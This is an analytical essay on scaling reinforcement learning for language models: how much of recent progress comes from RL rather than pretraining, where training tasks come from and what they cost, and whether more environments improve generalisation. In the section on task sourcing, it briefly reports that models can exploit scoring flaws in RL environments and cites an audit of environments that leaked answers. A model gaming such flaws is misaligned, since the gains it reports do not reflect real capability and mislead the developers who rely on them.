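Models with downloadable weights allow a more systematic comparison, because outsiders can measure every base model's loss on the same text. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted

index = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

Ivanov adjusted the losses so that different tokenizers did not affect them. He estimated that models gain 6.9 points per year when the loss stays the same (the coefficient c, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in the loss. The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

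The 52% figure is the best single number for this question so far, but it measures more than RL. It includes any gain over time that came without a lower loss, such as gains from longer reasoning or from training on the outputs of stronger models. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so it misses the first jump, from models like GPT-4o to models like o1, which was the largest in OpenAI's series. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may have divided their effort differently.

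### Training by RL and thinking for longer

RL costs a developer compute once, during training. Longer reasoning costs compute each time somebody uses the model. It would be useful to know which of them produced the gains, but the question may have no single answer, because RL is also what makes long reasoning pay off. A small invented example shows the difficulty:

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
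|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20% | 25% |
| After RL | 35% | 75% |

The pass rate rises by 55 points. If the developer counts RL first, with short answers, RL adds 15 points and longer reasoning adds the other 40, so RL gets 27% of the credit. If the developer counts longer reasoning first, longer reasoning adds only 5 points and RL adds the other 50, so RL gets 91%. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain comes from combining the two, and the split depends on which is counted first.

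In a 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord tried to estimate how much additional compute improves a model when it is spent on RL rather than on inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer. He compared two OpenAI graphs of o1's AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both lines are roughly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so Ord could only compare the lines' slopes. For the same proportional increase in compute, accuracy rose about half as much with RL as with inference.

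On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. If a developer can reach some level of accuracy by multiplying inference compute by *f*, reaching it through RL takes

RL multiplier = *f*²

Matching a 100-fold rise in inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

That sounds like a decisive argument against RL, but the cost also depends on where each kind of spending starts. Let *R* be what the developer has spent on RL so far, and *S* what it expects to spend on answering users over the model's lifetime. The RL route costs an extra *R*(*f*² − 1), and the inference route costs an extra *S*(*f* − 1). Dividing both by (*f* − 1) shows that RL is cheaper as long as

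*f* < *S*/*R* − 1

If answering users costs 100 times as much as RL has cost so far, RL is the cheaper option for any *f* up to 99, despite its shallower slope. If it costs 10 times as much, the limit falls to 9. Once RL costs half as much as answering users, it is never the cheaper option.

This restates Ord's argument about the low starting point. Large increases in RL were cheap only while *R* was small, which was no longer true once RL cost as much as pretraining, as with Grok 4. Ord inferred that companies could not expect RL to keep delivering gains at the same rate, and that more of the progress would have to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

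### How well has Ord's argument held up?

The slopes come from one model, one competition and two graphs without numbers on the compute axes, and they are probably the middle parts of S-shaped curves. On the steep part of such a curve, as in the mathematics runs by Khatri and colleagues, RL needed far less compute to raise scores than Ord's rule suggests. Past the plateau, it did worse than the rule suggests, because no increase in compute would have added another ten points. Ord's factor of 10,000 is best treated as a description of one pair of graphs from 2024, and it shouldn't be used to forecast a run with different tasks or a different base model.

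The rule also treats RL and inference compute as substitutes, although RL can increase how much performance improves with additional inference compute. Training a model to use long reasoning better makes each token it later generates more useful. Under METR's hypothesis about output tokens, this effect plays a large role. A full accounting would therefore credit RL with part of the apparent return on inference compute.

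Forecasts based on the low starting point are easier to check against events. At the start of 2026, the length of task that AI models could complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was growing about tenfold a year. Some forecasters expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. By November it had not slowed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. During the same period, several companies reported RL runs that used more GPU-hours than pretraining.

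The continued progress in 2026 is evidence against predictions that AI as a whole would slow down that year, but much weaker evidence against Ord's claim about RL, because pretraining also picked up. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year, with almost no change in loss. They gained 27.4 points in the nineteen months from o3 to Astra, or about 17 a year, while loss fell by 0.141. If better base models produced a fair part of the second gain, RL and longer reasoning must have added less per year than before, as expected if Ord is right. However, this comparison uses only three models, and the first period includes the one-time switch to long reasoning.

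Anthropic's figures suggest that it was still finding large gains outside pretraining in the second half of 2026, when Ord's argument implies they should have been fading. Between Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Fable 5.1, released in August, the index rose from 169.9 to 174.6 while the loss fell by only 0.002. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 with an almost identical loss. Anthropic may have tested the internal model before its later training was complete, which would exaggerate its gap with Fable 5.2.

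According to Epoch AI, the best score on the public index began to grow about 90% faster around April 2024, which roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing focus on RL. April is a little early for reasoning models, since OpenAI did not announce o1 until September, but an estimated break in a noisy trend can easily be a few months off. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the laboratories separately and found that the speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar that year, but their rate of improvement doubled towards the end of 2025. One explanation is that Anthropic scaled up RL later.

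Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist asks whether it instead came from large-scale RL, which had sped up OpenAI about a year earlier. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once and the lead passed from one to the other, so the frontier did not accelerate twice. The low starting point still matters, because each company gets its cheap increases in RL only once. But when two companies start at different times, the industry's progress can look smoother than either company's own.

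The explanation fits the timing and needs only one cause for both events, but it does not explain why the faster pace continued in a roughly straight line after each break. A one-time benefit from cheap RL should fade, though better pretraining could have taken over at both companies before it did. Anthropic's pretraining loss was also falling in 2026, so RL and pretraining could each have contributed to that year's faster pace, and the public scores are not enough to separate their contributions.

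### What else changed between the models

The gains that remain at equal loss still cannot go straight to RL compute, because several other things changed from one model to the next:

- Developers found better algorithms, which can raise a run's plateau without extra compute. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years, and cites the modest training compute of most Claude models of 2026 as a sign of it. A company can therefore owe a great deal to RL as a method and rather little to running it for longer.
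- Many developers add intermediate training between pretraining and RL, in which the model goes on predicting tokens but on selected material, such as worked solutions. This may lower the published loss or leave it unchanged, depending on when the company measures the loss and how closely the material resembles the test text.
- Distillation, training one model to imitate another's outputs, passes on gains from RL that the second model never went through. A small model can then look as if it learned very efficiently, when another model's training run paid for much of its skill.
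- Developers also chose better tasks, which raise the return on the same compute.
- Newer models often spend more tokens on each answer. A fair comparison would plot scores against the number of tokens used, but an index with one score per model hides that number.

Some of these factors also make it harder to separate pretraining from RL. Kaplan warns that if regulators or companies capped the pretraining loss, laboratories could quietly move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. The loss measured before RL would stay high, but the model would keep learning from text, and the resulting gain would be attributed to RL.

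## How far does the supply of tasks limit a run?

Recent progress is hard to attribute to RL compute alone, partly because tasks have also improved. Tasks play roughly the same role in RL as text does in pretraining. But while a model can nearly always learn to predict a body of text a little better, it learns nothing more from a task it already solves on every attempt. A developer's supply of useful scorable tasks therefore shrinks as the model masters them.

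GRPO needs groups of attempts with mixed results. If the model solves a task with probability *p* and makes eight independent attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Here p⁸ is the chance that all eight succeed, and (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that all eight fail.

| Pass rate on the task | Chance of a mixed group | Rollouts needed per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
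| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 70% | 94% | 8 |
| 90% | 57% | 14 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

Tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always solves waste most of the compute spent on them. As the model improves, its pass rate on each task rises until the task is too easy to be useful, so the developer has to keep adding harder ones.

Several people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of eight attempts includes both successes and failures only 15% of the time, compared with 73% for a group of 64, so a developer can use harder tasks by running more attempts per task. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible or just too hard for the model. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

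One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, probably because the model can then gain at most 30 more percentage points on it and could gain more on another task. The formula does not explain the choice, since 94% of groups still contain both successes and failures at that rate. Developers have not settled on one threshold. Microsoft AI used 80%, and Khatri and colleagues used 90%.

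The supply of useful tasks can also grow during a run, because tasks that were too hard at the start become learnable. One researcher therefore wanted tasks that share skills and cover a smooth range of difficulty, so that progress on easier ones raises the pass rate on harder ones. A company can also reuse its tasks for the next model. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories keep the environments they buy and feed old rollouts into later training. But a stronger base model can already do more of the old tasks when its run starts.

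### How often can a model repeat a task?

Tan and colleagues tested repetition by holding the total amount of training fixed and varying how many of the problems were distinct. In a run with a reuse factor of 25, the model went 25 times through a random subset one twenty-fifth the size of the total, working from easy to hard on each pass.

Training on each problem up to 25 times did not significantly worsen the final error rate on new problems. At 100 times, the model showed clear signs of overfitting, improving on the repeated problems at the expense of new ones. If the total equalled one pass through the full collection of about 50,000 problems, 25 uses per problem corresponds to about 2,000 distinct problems, and 100 uses to about 500. RL probably tolerates 25 uses because the model writes new attempts on every pass, so the training material changes even when the problems do not.

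The result covers only mathematics problems, and the runs were short. In a long run, the model may master a problem well before its 25th pass, and further repetition then wastes compute even if it does no harm. Agents could also learn the quirks of a particular environment, whereas mathematics problems have few quirks to learn. The long run by Khatri and colleagues also repeated its problems many times, and they did not rerun it with fresh problems. Its plateau could therefore have come from the problems, the model or the recipe.

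Repeating tasks more often would lower the 10,000-year estimate by Barnett and colleagues, which assumed that developers would repeat tasks only as often as DeepSeek did. R1-Zero's training drew about 333,000 questions, so if it used all of DeepSeek's roughly 90,000 reasoning and coding tasks, each came up fewer than four times on average. With 25 passes over each task, the same amount of training would need about 1,500 years' worth of tasks. That assumes the mathematics result holds for software and office work, which nobody has shown.

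### Where tasks come from

Code repositories are the easiest source to automate. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, and expect that laboratories do something similar. The pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 30,000 repositories. It selects changes that the project accepted, that come with a good description of the problem, and that add or alter tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and the pipeline runs the tests. It keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and the change doesn't break any test that passed before. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests.

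Another method, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working projects. A language model inserts subtle errors or undoes past changes, and simpler programs make mechanical edits such as deleting a loop. The method keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one existing test. A company can apply both methods to the same repository. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just for their private code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2, about three times as many as for R1.

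Creating tasks based on office work usually takes more human labour. Software engineers build the environment, often a copy of a program such as Slack or Excel. Doctors, lawyers or finance professionals then design the tasks, write expected solutions and specify how to score attempts. Data vendors recruit these people for the laboratories. The largest vendors include Surge, Mercor and Handshake, which mostly sold human-labelled data before they began selling environments.

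Barber and Denain's interviewees expected office workflows to grow quickly. Some thought demand for mathematics tasks was shrinking, because they are easy to make but the skills carry over less well to other work.

Interviewees said that finding experts is fairly easy and that the main bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. For example, contractors may secretly hand the job to a language model. One laboratory researcher complained that many vendors use AI to build buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. It takes many rounds of testing to remove scoring flaws that a model can exploit, and some still get through. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the log of past code changes.

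### Prices and budgets

Most of the public prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The figure for a simple copy of a website comes from Kourabi and Patel, who also say that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000 |
| One very complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
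| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | $300,000 to $500,000, or often over $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Anthropic has the largest reported budget for RL environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Whether it did so is not public. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training compute at $4.1 billion. The company's total compute spending has since risen sharply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026 alone, though it covers more than training.

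A budget of $1 billion would buy between 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each and 5 million at $200 each. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task over its lifetime, so training on all of them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. With cheap tasks, Anthropic would have run out of money for compute long before it ran out of tasks. A company with this much money is more likely to run short of good tasks at the right difficulty than of tasks in general.

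Spending kept rising in 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report based on a leaked financial document, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The revenue includes evaluations and other kinds of data, so it does not measure RL spending. But Mercor is moving further into RL. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that in July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds environments.

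### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

The $2,400 estimate comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They expected an attempt at a frontier task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year, and priced the tokens at $15 per million, which xAI then charged for Grok 4:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per run

If a laboratory uses each task in five runs, it spends a total of $2,400 on compute per task. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to save money on a task that will use this much compute. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from mass-produced tasks, whether computer-generated or written by low-paid contractors.

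Mechanize has a business interest in the argument, but the estimate is reasonable. DeepSeek made 16 attempts at a time rather than 64, but if R1-Zero trained on 90,000 tasks, it made about 59 attempts at each over the run. Using the market price of tokens is more debatable, because that price includes a profit margin. Erdil and colleagues defend it as an opportunity cost, since the company could have sold the same capacity to customers, but this holds only if customers would have bought it. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic imply that computation for users cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, which would lower the estimate to around $1,440.

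High compute costs do not by themselves mean that the expensive task is the better purchase. Suppose training on any task costs *c*, a cheap task costs $100, and an expensive one costs $2,000. If the cheap task teaches the model a fraction *q* of what the expensive one does, the cheap one gives more learning per dollar when

*q* > (*c* + 100) / (*c* + 2,000)

If *c* is $2,400, the model has to learn at least 57% as much from the cheap task as from the expensive one for the cheap task to be as good a purchase. If *c* is $100, 10% is enough. These figures assume that the company can buy as many tasks of either kind as it wants, and that what the model learns from them adds up. Erdil and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for long agent tasks but weak for short puzzles. A broken task, with *q* at or below zero, isn't worth buying at any price.

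Most of the prices that Barber and Denain collected are below the predicted few thousand dollars. But laboratories pay far more than $100 for many tasks, which suggests that they accept much of the argument.

### Can models write their own tasks?

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, used a language model to write programming problems for other models. They first compared training on 25,000 real coding problems with training on 81,000. Performance levelled off early with both, so more than tripling the number of problems brought little improvement.

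They then gave a "teacher" model a snippet of existing code and prompted it to write a problem inspired by it. A "student" model attempted the problem 32 times. The teacher received the pass rate and some sample solutions, then made the problem harder if the student succeeded in more than 65% of attempts, or easier if it failed them all. The cycle ran for six rounds per snippet.

In one example, the student had to count the combinations of dice that add up to a given total. It solved the problem on seven of eight attempts, so the teacher added a limit on the number of dice, and the student then solved it on two of eight. If those results reflect the true pass rates, the change raised the chance that a group of eight attempts would include both successes and failures from 66% to 90%. Easier versions are also useful because they help the student work up to problems it could not otherwise begin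 to solve.

Adding 20,000 of these problems to the 25,000 real ones improved coding performance for models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models did not train for more steps on the larger set, so they saw each problem fewer times. An 8-billion-parameter model also scored higher on most of the coding measures when trained on the mixed set than when trained on 81,000 real problems. Problems based on random code worked better than problems based on solutions to the real ones, apparently because they were more varied. The kind of problem seems to matter more than the number, which fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that the number of distinct problems matters little within wide limits.

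This success is partly due to how easy code is to check. The teacher only has to write a function and some inputs. Running the function produces the correct outputs, so the teacher doesn't need to know them. A legal memo or a marketing plan can't be checked this way, so a model would have to write the scoring rules as well as the task. Kourabi and Patel see promise in rubrics written by models but say that people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026.

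The teacher was also a strong reasoning model with about 120 billion parameters, much larger than the models that trained on its problems. A laboratory training its best model has no stronger one to write the tasks. Sancaktar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a teacher and student played against each other and the gains levelled off, and they attribute this to the teacher's limits. They did not train their own teacher, and they matched the difficulty of its problems to a weaker setting of the teacher model rather than to the models in training, so a better-matched system might do more.

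The experiment does not refute Erdil and colleagues, because its problems were short and the models answered without long reasoning. Computation per task was therefore low, and cheap tasks have the advantage under that condition. Models can also take over parts of the work of making expensive tasks, as they already do when installing repositories and inserting bugs. Mercor's revenue suggests that laboratories had not yet replaced the experts by mid-2026.

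### Does access to data give a company an advantage?

Many RL tasks draw on material that, unlike public web text, only some companies can easily get. Kourabi and Patel argue that the coding-tool companies Cursor and Windsurf can train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources because they have records of how people use their products. They think Google is even better placed, because it owns widely used office software and can see how hundreds of millions of people work with it. Other laboratories partner with software companies that know their own products' workflows, as Anthropic does with Benchling in biology.

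Vendors make the same argument about expert labour. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it". The post announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation.

The debate over task supply also extends to foreign policy. Lawfare points out that almost no laws govern American data vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies, and cites reports that the six leading Chinese laboratories spend more than $500 million a year with these vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers a broader range of services than RL environments, and that there is no separate estimate for environments alone.

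This spending shows what companies expect from the data, and they know more than outsiders do. But they could be paying mainly because they fear falling behind, and they would need to buy many tasks to find out which ones help. Even the high price of exclusive rights is weak evidence of an advantage. A vendor that could otherwise sell an environment to four or five laboratories would have to charge about four or five times as much to make up for the lost sales.

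Evidence about the effect on capability is much weaker. Kourabi and Patel credit purchased environments for much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 without comparing those models with versions trained without the purchases. Cursor succeeded with user data, but it also used a great deal of RL compute, so the value of the data alone is unclear. Sancaktar and colleagues held the model and training budget fixed and showed that the choice of tasks can matter. However, they used public code and a freely downloadable model, so the better tasks did not depend on privileged access.

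Buying tasks may also give a laboratory only a short-lived advantage. The Information reports that the start-ups selling training data seem to have no lasting protection against competitors. Anthropic has tried many of them, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants a crowded market so that prices fall. When Meta absorbed much of the vendor Scale AI, several laboratories stopped buying from Scale so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most, and other vendors took over the work. User records and internal workflows are harder to replace than a vendor, so they are a more plausible source of lasting advantage.

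Some people expect a large jump in capability once companies obtain enough good environments, because they think earlier RL runs had plenty of compute but poor tasks. The LessWrong post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* describes this view sceptically. The view is plausible, given how many defective environments buyers report. But its supporters can explain away any disappointing run by blaming the environments, unless they say beforehand which ones are good enough and how much improvement to expect.

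## Do more environments make a model more general?

The third premise of the case for scaling RL is that training in more environments makes a model better in ones it has never seen. If so, practice in a copy of Slack should also help a model use other office software. Most public experiments support this premise, but only a few varied the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed.

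### What counts as another environment?

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three activities that all go by the name of scaling environments:

- More rollouts: the model makes more attempts at the same tasks.
- More tasks: the developer adds goals or starting conditions but keeps the rules, for example by adding new bugs to a repository the model already works in.
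- More sets of rules: the developer changes which actions the model can take, how the world responds to them, what the model gets to see, or what feedback it receives.

The paper reserves the term "environment scaling" for adding new sets of rules. Two environments count as one if no way of acting would let a model tell them apart, however different their code is. The paper argues that only new rules teach a model to cope with unfamiliar rules, but it does not test this.

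The number of environments in a collection depends on what one counts. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) had a language model write 64 apps in eight categories, such as shopping and music, and then generate 458,752 tasks in them. Each task comes in a standard software format for RL environments, so the collection holds 8, 64 or 458,752 environments, depending on whether one counts categories, apps or tasks. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used about 2,400 reported issues from 11 repositories for software repair, and built variants of each repository with different test programs and editing tools. They count 128 environments, but one could also count the 11 repositories or the 2,400 issues.

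The definition by Zhang and colleagues settles some of these cases. Under it, a new issue in the same repository with the same tools is a new task, not a new environment. The definition is less clear for text puzzles. Sorting a list and solving a Sudoku have different goals and checking programs, but in both the model reads a problem and writes an answer, so they could be two environments or two tasks in one environment.

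Reported counts, from Anthropic's thousands to Lambert's million, are hard to compare because they may not count the same thing. DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks for V3.2 are 24,667 environments if each repository snapshot is an environment, but perhaps only one if the command line is the environment. Even a well-defined count would not show what the environments contributed. To measure that, a company would have to train the same model again with fewer environments and the same compute.

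### How much carries over from a single environment?

If skills carried over well from one environment to the next, a developer would need only a few. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA has the model answer questions with a search engine. TextCraft is a game about crafting items, ALFWorld is a household described in text, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. These are the success rates of the larger model, in percent:

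| RL training in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Five of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments fell. The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment, 18.5 points, came in WebShop after training in SearchQA, probably because both require good search queries. The largest loss came in WebShop after training in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

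A second environment did not always help. Training in TextCraft raised the WebShop score to 38.3%, but further training in BabyAI cut it to 23%. The order mattered too. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored almost 16 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order. Training in all five environments gave good results in all five, but then none of them could test the model on something unfamiliar. Each added environment also brought its own training data, so these experiments do not separate the effect of the number of environments from the effect of the added data.

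*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports that RL in one domain often lowers performance in others. Training on SciWorld did the least damage, followed closely by Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The paper links their advantage to how much planning they require. The choice of environments therefore matters a lot in a small collection. In a large one, the good and bad environments may average out, but five environments are too few to show whether they do.

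### What happens as developers add environments?

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or finding an integral, and checks the answers. Once the model solves 90% of the hardest problems it is given, the program makes them harder. The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on up to 256 of the others. Training on more environments consistently improved results on the 50 held-out ones.

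This is good evidence that variety helps. Even a small set of environments could supply unlimited new problems, so the larger sets' advantage did not come from repeating problems less. However, the same team built the test environments in the same style as the training ones, and all of them pose a text problem with a checkable answer. A gain on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar office program.

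Zeng and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments, which raised its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing the model's original RL training instead, with over three times the compute, added only 0.5 points. But the model had already stopped improving on its original data, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of new problems at a suitable difficulty.

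*Agent-World* (2026) covers a wider range, from no training environments to 1,978. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with large gains up to 500 environments and smaller ones after that. About half of the increase came from the web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. If each environment brought its own tasks, the model trained on 1,978 environments also practised on far more tasks than the model trained on ten, so the results don't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks.

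In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 85 environments based on real online services. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 or all 85 environments, first by imitating worked examples and then with RL. They tested the models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a model uses software tools over a series of requests. Scores rose with more environments at every model size, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75, which the researchers describe as diminishing returns.

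Their data cannot support that description. The first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of environments, the first step would bring about three times the gain of the second (ln(75/50) ÷ ln(85/75) ≈ 3.2). The full collection also has 2,575 training examples, about 30 per environment. If the smaller sets included only the examples for their own environments, the run with 50 environments had about 1,500, and the extra examples in the larger sets could explain some of the improvement.

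Song, Chang and colleagues (*EnvScaler*, 2026) built 191 environments and used 140 for supervised training and 51 for RL. They varied the number of environments only in the supervised training, in which a 4-billion-parameter model imitated a stronger one. Scores rose most between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that. Some of the early gain probably came from general lessons about calling tools, which a model could learn from almost any environment.

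A second test by Song and colleagues is more informative. They ranked their training environments by similarity to those in BFCL and trained the model on the most similar half, the least similar half or a random half. All three versions scored around 32%, compared with 25.4% before training and 34.9% with the full set. The model had therefore learned something that did not depend on the training environments closely resembling the test. However, the researchers measured similarity from descriptions of topics and tools, and all the environments share the same basic format of calling functions and reading the results.

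Comparing collections by different teams gives no support to the idea that the largest number wins. Xu and colleagues tested their model against models trained on EnvScaler and on Agent World Model, a collection of 526 environments. Szot and colleagues later added a model trained on their 64 apps. All four started from the same 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3:

| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Multi-turn BFCL score |
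|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 33.5% |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8% |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0% |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5% |
| Apps by Szot and colleagues | 64 | 458,752 | 50.5% |

The results rank in the reverse order of the environment counts. But the teams used different training methods, and Szot and colleagues had far more tasks, so this does not mean that fewer environments are better. The differences in quality, tasks and training were large enough to hide any effect of the number of environments. With the 8-billion-parameter model, EnvScaler did better than EnvFactory.

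### Holding the number of tasks fixed

A fairer test gives every model the same number of tasks and changes only how they are spread across types. Sancaktar and colleagues, whose model-written coding problems came up earlier, ran a small test of this kind. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 problems of a single type, writing a program from a description and examples. They trained another copy on 5,000 problems of that type and 5,000 of each of three others: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

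The model trained on four types did better on mathematics than the model trained on one, though neither had practised it. On new coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The single-type model got better at easy problems but worse at medium ones, a problem the four-type model avoided.

Because the number of problems was the same, this is clear evidence that the mixture was better, but weaker evidence that the number of types was the reason. One type, predicting a program's output, requires careful step-by-step calculation and might have produced most of the gain in mathematics by itself. To find out, the researchers would have to train a separate model on 20,000 problems of each type.

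They also trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on the four-type mixture and compared it with one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The mixture again gave better results in mathematics and in coding with ten attempts. But the two sets differed in the source and number of their problems, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of environments.

Szot and colleagues did much the same on a far larger scale, with 849 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. RL for so many models would have cost too much, so they trained each model to imitate successful attempts by a stronger one. The best number of apps depended on the total number of tasks. Eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks, and 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more. Spreading 512 tasks over eight apps, or 4,096 over 64, gives 64 tasks per app, so a model may need a few dozen tasks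 in one app before it gains more from a new one.

They fitted this formula to the results:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ · log₂(A · S · D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ · log₂ T)^ν

σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A is the number of apps, T is the number of tasks per app, S is the number of different starting databases for each task, and D is the amount of irrelevant data in each database. The remaining letters are constants. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second determines how close the model gets to it. Adding tasks in the same apps therefore eventually stops helping, while adding apps raises the ceiling.

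The researchers fitted the formula to the three quarters of the runs that used the least compute, then used it to predict the rest. The average error was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the total number of tasks. But the formula multiplies A, S and D together, so it predicts the same effect from doubling the number of apps as from doubling the number of starting databases per task. It is therefore not specifically a law about the number of environments.

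The benefit of more varied environments also shrank as models grew. Szot and colleagues used 32,768 tasks in total to compare a set of 32 apps with a more varied set of 64 apps, which also had more databases and more irrelevant data. On AppWorld, a test with simulated phone apps that were not in the training set, the more varied set improved results by 6.6 points for the model with 4 billion parameters, 3.2 points at 9 billion and 0.3 points at 27 billion.

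Adding difficult environments could help less in RL than in imitation, at least until the model is good enough to succeed in them occasionally. A model can imitate a stronger model's success in an app where all its own attempts would fail, but in RL it would get no useful signal from that app.

### A proposed scaling law for RL

He and colleagues ran the closest thing to a full test with RL. They measured performance as the negative logarithm of the success rate, L = −ln(success rate), which falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%. They then varied one quantity at a time and fitted

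L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the quantity that they varied and L∞ is the part of the loss that remains however large D gets. A larger α means a faster improvement. The main results come from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solves mathematics problems with Python:

| What grew | Range | α | Cut in the removable loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 25% |
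| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per task in each environment | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 7% |

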